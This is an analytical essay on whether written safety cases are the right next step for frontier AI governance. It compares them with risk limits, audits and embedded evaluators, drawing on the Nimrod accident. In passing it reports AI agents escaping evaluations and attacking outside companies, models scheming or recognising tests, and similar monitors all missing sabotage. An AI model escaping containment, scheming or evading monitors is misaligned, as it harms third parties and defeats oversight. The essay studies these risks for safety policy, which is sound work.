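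The rewritten Preparedness Framework doesn't seem to have appeared either. OpenAI said in August that the new version would bring its safeguards for training and deployment together. In mid-November, Kumari still described the company as testing models under the existing framework, and the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra uses that framework's levels. It rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for self-improvement. For now, the rules for training are therefore spread over several posts, which OpenAI can revise more easily than a framework that its board committee oversees.

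Within hours of Amodei's essay of 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a version of the same idea for the whole industry. Every company would have to prove its safeguards adequate each time its models were about to pass an agreed limit on capability. For the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they cited OpenAI's own pause, which had put the company at a competitive disadvantage when it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards.

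The proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A developer can track perplexity throughout training without letting the model do anything dangerous. But Pachocki acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

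## Whether safety cases are the right next step

By November 2026, the three companies that wrote the first frontier safety frameworks were all using some kind of written safety argument. OpenAI required an approved safety case for its agentic research jobs, Google DeepMind used safety cases to help assess models that reached a critical level, and Anthropic's risk reports had much of the same structure. This doesn't show that the method works. Safety engineers were arguing about whether it does long before anyone applied it to AI, and some AI safety researchers would rather companies wrote a different kind of document or gave outsiders access.

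### What developers would have to do differently

The best reason to require safety cases is that an inconclusive test would not be enough on its own to justify releasing a model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 although ARC Evals had not tested the final model or a fine-tuned version for the ability to copy itself. If a safety case had been required, the missing tests would have left a gap in OpenAI's argument, and the company would have had to run them, find another argument or delay the release.

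Developers also publish system cards full of test results and leave readers to work out which results the release decision depended on. In a safety case, they have to connect the evidence to a conclusion, which gives critics a specific argument to challenge. Because Anthropic had written down both its February evidence on automated research and the conclusion it was meant to support, METR could show that the evidence was inadequate.

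Requiring developers to argue that their systems are safe adapts to new systems better than a fixed rule does. Anthropic's first policy treated theft of the model weights as the main danger during training, so it was little help with an agent that attacks another company during a test. A developer that must show a test is safe has to think about what its current model could do in that test.

British industry is the usual precedent for safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation. Wide use doesn't show that the method works, and the best-known example of its failure is a British military aircraft.

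### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe, a danger that had existed for decades.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team produced between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, didn't catch the failures.

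Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have revealed the fire danger and prevented the accident. He wanted shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft, and he wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Nimrod is therefore stronger evidence that a bad safety case can hide a danger than that a good one would have revealed it.

AI developers could make the same mistake with a much shorter record. In its August risk report, Anthropic counted its experience with earlier models as a reason to think the new ones weren't severely misaligned. That is legitimate evidence, but a new AI model may differ from the last one far more than a Nimrod changed from one year to the next. OpenAI's rule that research jobs can't start without an approved safety case creates another temptation, because the quickest way to start is to copy a case that somebody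 has already approved.

### Thin evidence and confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, reviewed the evidence for safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She found articles describing or recommending them, but little evidence that they reduce accidents.

Evidence that safety cases reduce accidents would be hard to get. Suppose an industry has one major accident every ten years on average, and safety cases would halve that rate. The expected number of accidents over 50 years would fall from five to 2.5. But even if safety cases did nothing, there would be about a 12% chance of two accidents or fewer, so 50 years of records from one industry might not show whether they worked. Detailed rules and outside audits are about as hard to test this way, so the lack of evidence is a better reason to keep expectations modest than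 to choose another method.

Researchers could test whether the structure of a safety case helps people notice a bad argument. They could plant errors in descriptions of AI systems, write some descriptions as safety cases and others as ordinary reports, and count how many errors reviewers find in each format. The experiment wouldn't show whether safety cases prevent disasters.

Leveson also thinks the method invites confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and may explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants analysts to look for ways the system could cause harm instead. OpenAI's dissent reports partly address this by requiring someone outside the training team to argue against the safety case. But the Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, so independence alone is not enough. A reviewer also needs time, access and an incentive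 to find faults.

### Short timelines and motivated reasoning

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects that if very capable models arrive within a few years, competition and unsolved technical problems will keep companies from making safety cases strong enough to show that these models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. He argues this in his essay *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025).

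The pace of events in 2026 supports him. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after deciding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. The practical work in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took eight weeks. In a November post, which Common Dreams reproduces, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but six weeks wouldn't have been long enough to run that trial.

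Greenblatt also fears that requiring safety cases could bias a company's own reasoning. If a company can release a model only after concluding that the risk is acceptable, its staff have a strong motive to reach that conclusion. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he recommends that companies publish the evidence about their models' risks, including unfavourable evidence, without having to prove that the models are safe.

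Anthropic's correction of its February report fits this view. The company would probably have found it harder to admit that it had overlooked its contractors' platforms if the higher risk rating had required it to withdraw a model. But a reader might ask what use the rating is if changing it has no consequences.

Risk reports are also vulnerable to the bad faith Greenblatt worries about. thezvi values the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, but he doesn't see how a law could specify one that xAI or Meta, or even Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, would find difficult to game if they wanted to. He thinks that, at best, outsiders would notice that a company had ignored the spirit of the exercise.

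### The risk assessment underneath

Feakins and colleagues think that Greenblatt is criticising a poor version of the method and that his complaint resembles their own. Safety engineers are supposed to collect evidence about risks throughout a system's development, then use the safety case to explain what they found and what they did about it. If AI researchers write a safety case without doing that work first, they may well produce the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave described.

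In many proposals for AI safety cases, the developer tests a finished model and argues that it can be released because the tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which engineers make safe through decisions during design, with tests such as simulated bird strikes as only one step. Buhl and colleagues and Clymer and colleagues recommended safety cases partly because other dangerous industries use them. If AI safety cases omit those industries' safety practices, the industries' experience is no reason to expect AI safety cases to work.

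Feakins and colleagues object to an earlier proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one stage affect the risks at others. For example, a developer that filters attack code out of its pretraining data might need less containment later. The same criticism applies to OpenAI's September guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning.

Their corrected example begins with a risk assessment. For a model that might help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, it runs roughly as follows:

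1. The developer tries to remove the hazard, which comes from weapons-related material in the training data. It can't remove all of it because there is too much data.
2. It reduces the remaining risk with RLHF, but the model still answers some harmful requests.
3. It adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering, to deal with some of those.
4. A named risk owner decides whether to accept what remains. This includes a side effect, since RLHF can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

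The developer builds the argument from this work. The top-level claim is that the system doesn't lead to a catastrophic impact. This claim could be false if the model helps with a weapon or only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each of these two events, the developer makes separate arguments about what it did during development, at release and afterwards, and cites evidence for each one.

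The order would matter for the imaginary hacking model, whose developer took the finished model as given and built account checks around it. Under this approach, the developer would first have considered leaving working attack code out of the training data, and would have had to record why it kept the code in.

But the example is basic and covers only two of many possible dangers, and structuring an argument better doesn't fill gaps in the science. Feakins and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to reduce the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Even 1% would be far too high for a widely used model, and the result comes from tests, which models can sometimes distinguish from real use.

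Feakins and colleagues also run into a problem with extreme harms. If the end of civilisation counts as infinitely bad, any nonzero chance of it makes the risk infinite. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop when the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Taken literally, the principle doesn't solve the problem, because no finite cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss. Somebody still has to put a finite value on the loss or choose a probability that the developer must stay below.

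### Whether AI has the necessary data

Aviation does have such a probability, but AI lacks the means engineers use to meet it. A catastrophic failure must happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. To demonstrate this by testing alone, an aircraft maker would need about three billion flight-hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

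Engineers estimate how often a whole system will fail by combining the failure rates of its parts. If an aircraft has three independent systems for the same job, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. Engineers can support these figures with records of how such parts fail, and they understand the causes well enough to separate the systems so that their failures are independent.

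An AI developer could try the same calculation with three monitors that each miss one in a thousand sabotage attempts. But if the monitors are similar models with similar training, an attempt that one misses may get past all three, and the combined miss rate could stay close to one in a thousand. Nobody can yet explain in enough detail why models misbehave to rule that out. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the rapid pace of change, and find that developers have made only limited use of established hazard analysis techniques for frontier AI.

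AI companies have plenty of data on small failures because people use their models constantly. But a developer may replace a model within months, before anyone knows how well its record predicts its successor's. Nimrod also shows that decades of data can mislead people who don't look for the cause of a danger. Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs, which are running lists of known dangers and who must deal with each. A log that included near misses, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment, would help a developer learn about causes before an accident, and it would require very little new science.

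The missing knowledge matters more for some claims than for others. A developer can use tests much like those in the cyber template to support a claim that a weak model can't write working malware. A claim that a training job can't reach the internet depends largely on ordinary computer security, although OpenAI got this wrong twice in 2026. The claim that a very capable model has no hidden aims depends most on knowledge that nobody has.

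### What the alternatives would catch

Other checks could supplement or replace safety cases. One is a numerical risk limit, which would provide the pass mark that most company documents lack. An honest risk estimate would then show whether a developer accepts more risk than the public would tolerate. But a developer could also meet the limit by leaving a danger out of the estimate, perhaps without realising it.

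An independent audit is better suited to finding omissions, because someone who reads only a company's argument can't easily notice what its writers forgot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper led by Miles Brundage, proposes that outsiders use deep access to confidential information to verify companies' safety and security claims. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. An auditor could have caught the platform missing from Anthropic's February report by asking for a list of every place where the company's models run.

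How well an auditor can judge a safety case depends largely on what evidence the auditor sees. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and a staff survey. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR during other work. An auditor without that relationship would have had to rely more on the report's summaries.

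Outsiders can also compare companies, which is hard to do from inside one. In a pilot covering mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were misaligned. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. A team with that access can notice when one company lacks a precaution the others take.

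Embedded evaluators go further by working inside the company for longer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the developer may have used the model internally for a long time. Tests of the final version also reveal little about the company's monitoring or its response to warning signs. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack is a good example of the problem. It happened earlier in development, so tests of the final version couldn't have caught it.

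In October, Anthropic began giving METR employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They may publish without prior approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

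Six evaluators will miss a great deal. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that keeping up with the internal documents would take most of their capacity. He compared them unfavourably with the teams of resident examiners at large banks, and thought the number of evaluators should grow as models become more capable. thezvi adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

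OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, would require developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before each capability limit. It would also have society limit how far AI may surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. The limits could change as safeguards improve and human abilities grow.

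The proposal starts with monitoring because, according to Infocom, OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. This is a sensible starting point, since a company that can no longer tell what its model is doing loses much of the evidence for any later claim about the model's behaviour. OpenAI has also called on governments to set common standards for when development should slow or stop, and has said that meeting those standards should take priority over faster progress.

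The proposal would also need something like a safety case to work, because a company can't prove its safeguards adequate without an argument that somebody else can judge. A safety case, in turn, needs a point at which a weak argument stops the work. The various checks would catch different failures:

| Check | What it would probably catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | A gap between the evidence and the conclusion | False evidence, or a danger nobody has thought of |
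| Numerical risk limit | A developer that openly accepts too much risk | A danger missing from the estimate |
| Independent audit | Safeguards that exist only on paper | Changes between audits |
| Embedded evaluators | Shortcuts and warning signs during development | Whatever a small team has no time or permission to examine |
| Capability limit with proof of safeguards | A developer that builds a stronger model before it can monitor it | Harm from a model below the limit |

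The July attack would probably have tested all of these. A safety case for the evaluation would have needed evidence that someone was monitoring the agents, and nobody was monitoring the one that escaped. But the people writing it might have underestimated the model, as OpenAI did, and so might an embedded evaluator. Containment strong enough for a much more capable model would have protected Hugging Face even if everyone had underestimated this one.

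### Replacement, final document or premature formality

People who call safety cases the next step can mean different things. If safety cases replaced frameworks, developers would have no standing thresholds and would argue separately that each model is safe. Anthropic moved partway in this direction with version 3 of its policy. Judging each model separately allows for unexpected developments, but a developer could then choose its limit while arguing that the model meets it. A framework also settles matters that shouldn't be reopened for each model, such as who can stop a release.

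The safety case makes more sense as the final document in a process that includes the framework. The developer sets its risk tolerance and stopping rules in advance, assesses the risks while building the model, and explains in the safety case why the result is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues want something similar, but they would have developers start the safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. Embedded evaluators could check the safety case's factual claims, and a regulator or another outside body could decide whether it was good enough, but nobody outside the companies has that job yet.

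Critics who call safety cases a premature formality are right about the most ambitious ones. No developer can yet argue rigorously that a highly capable model has no hidden aims, and calling a weaker argument a safety case could make it look more reliable than it is. Using the term "risk case", as Haddon-Cave prefers, or "risk report", as Greenblatt prefers, would at least avoid implying that the model is safe.

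Waiting for better science has its own downside, because developers are already training and releasing these models based on some belief about the risk. Amodei, for example, believes AI can be built safely. thezvi replies that he sees no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or how Amodei would find out if he were wrong. A written argument would give critics an answer to examine, even if it wasn't good enough to justify going ahead.
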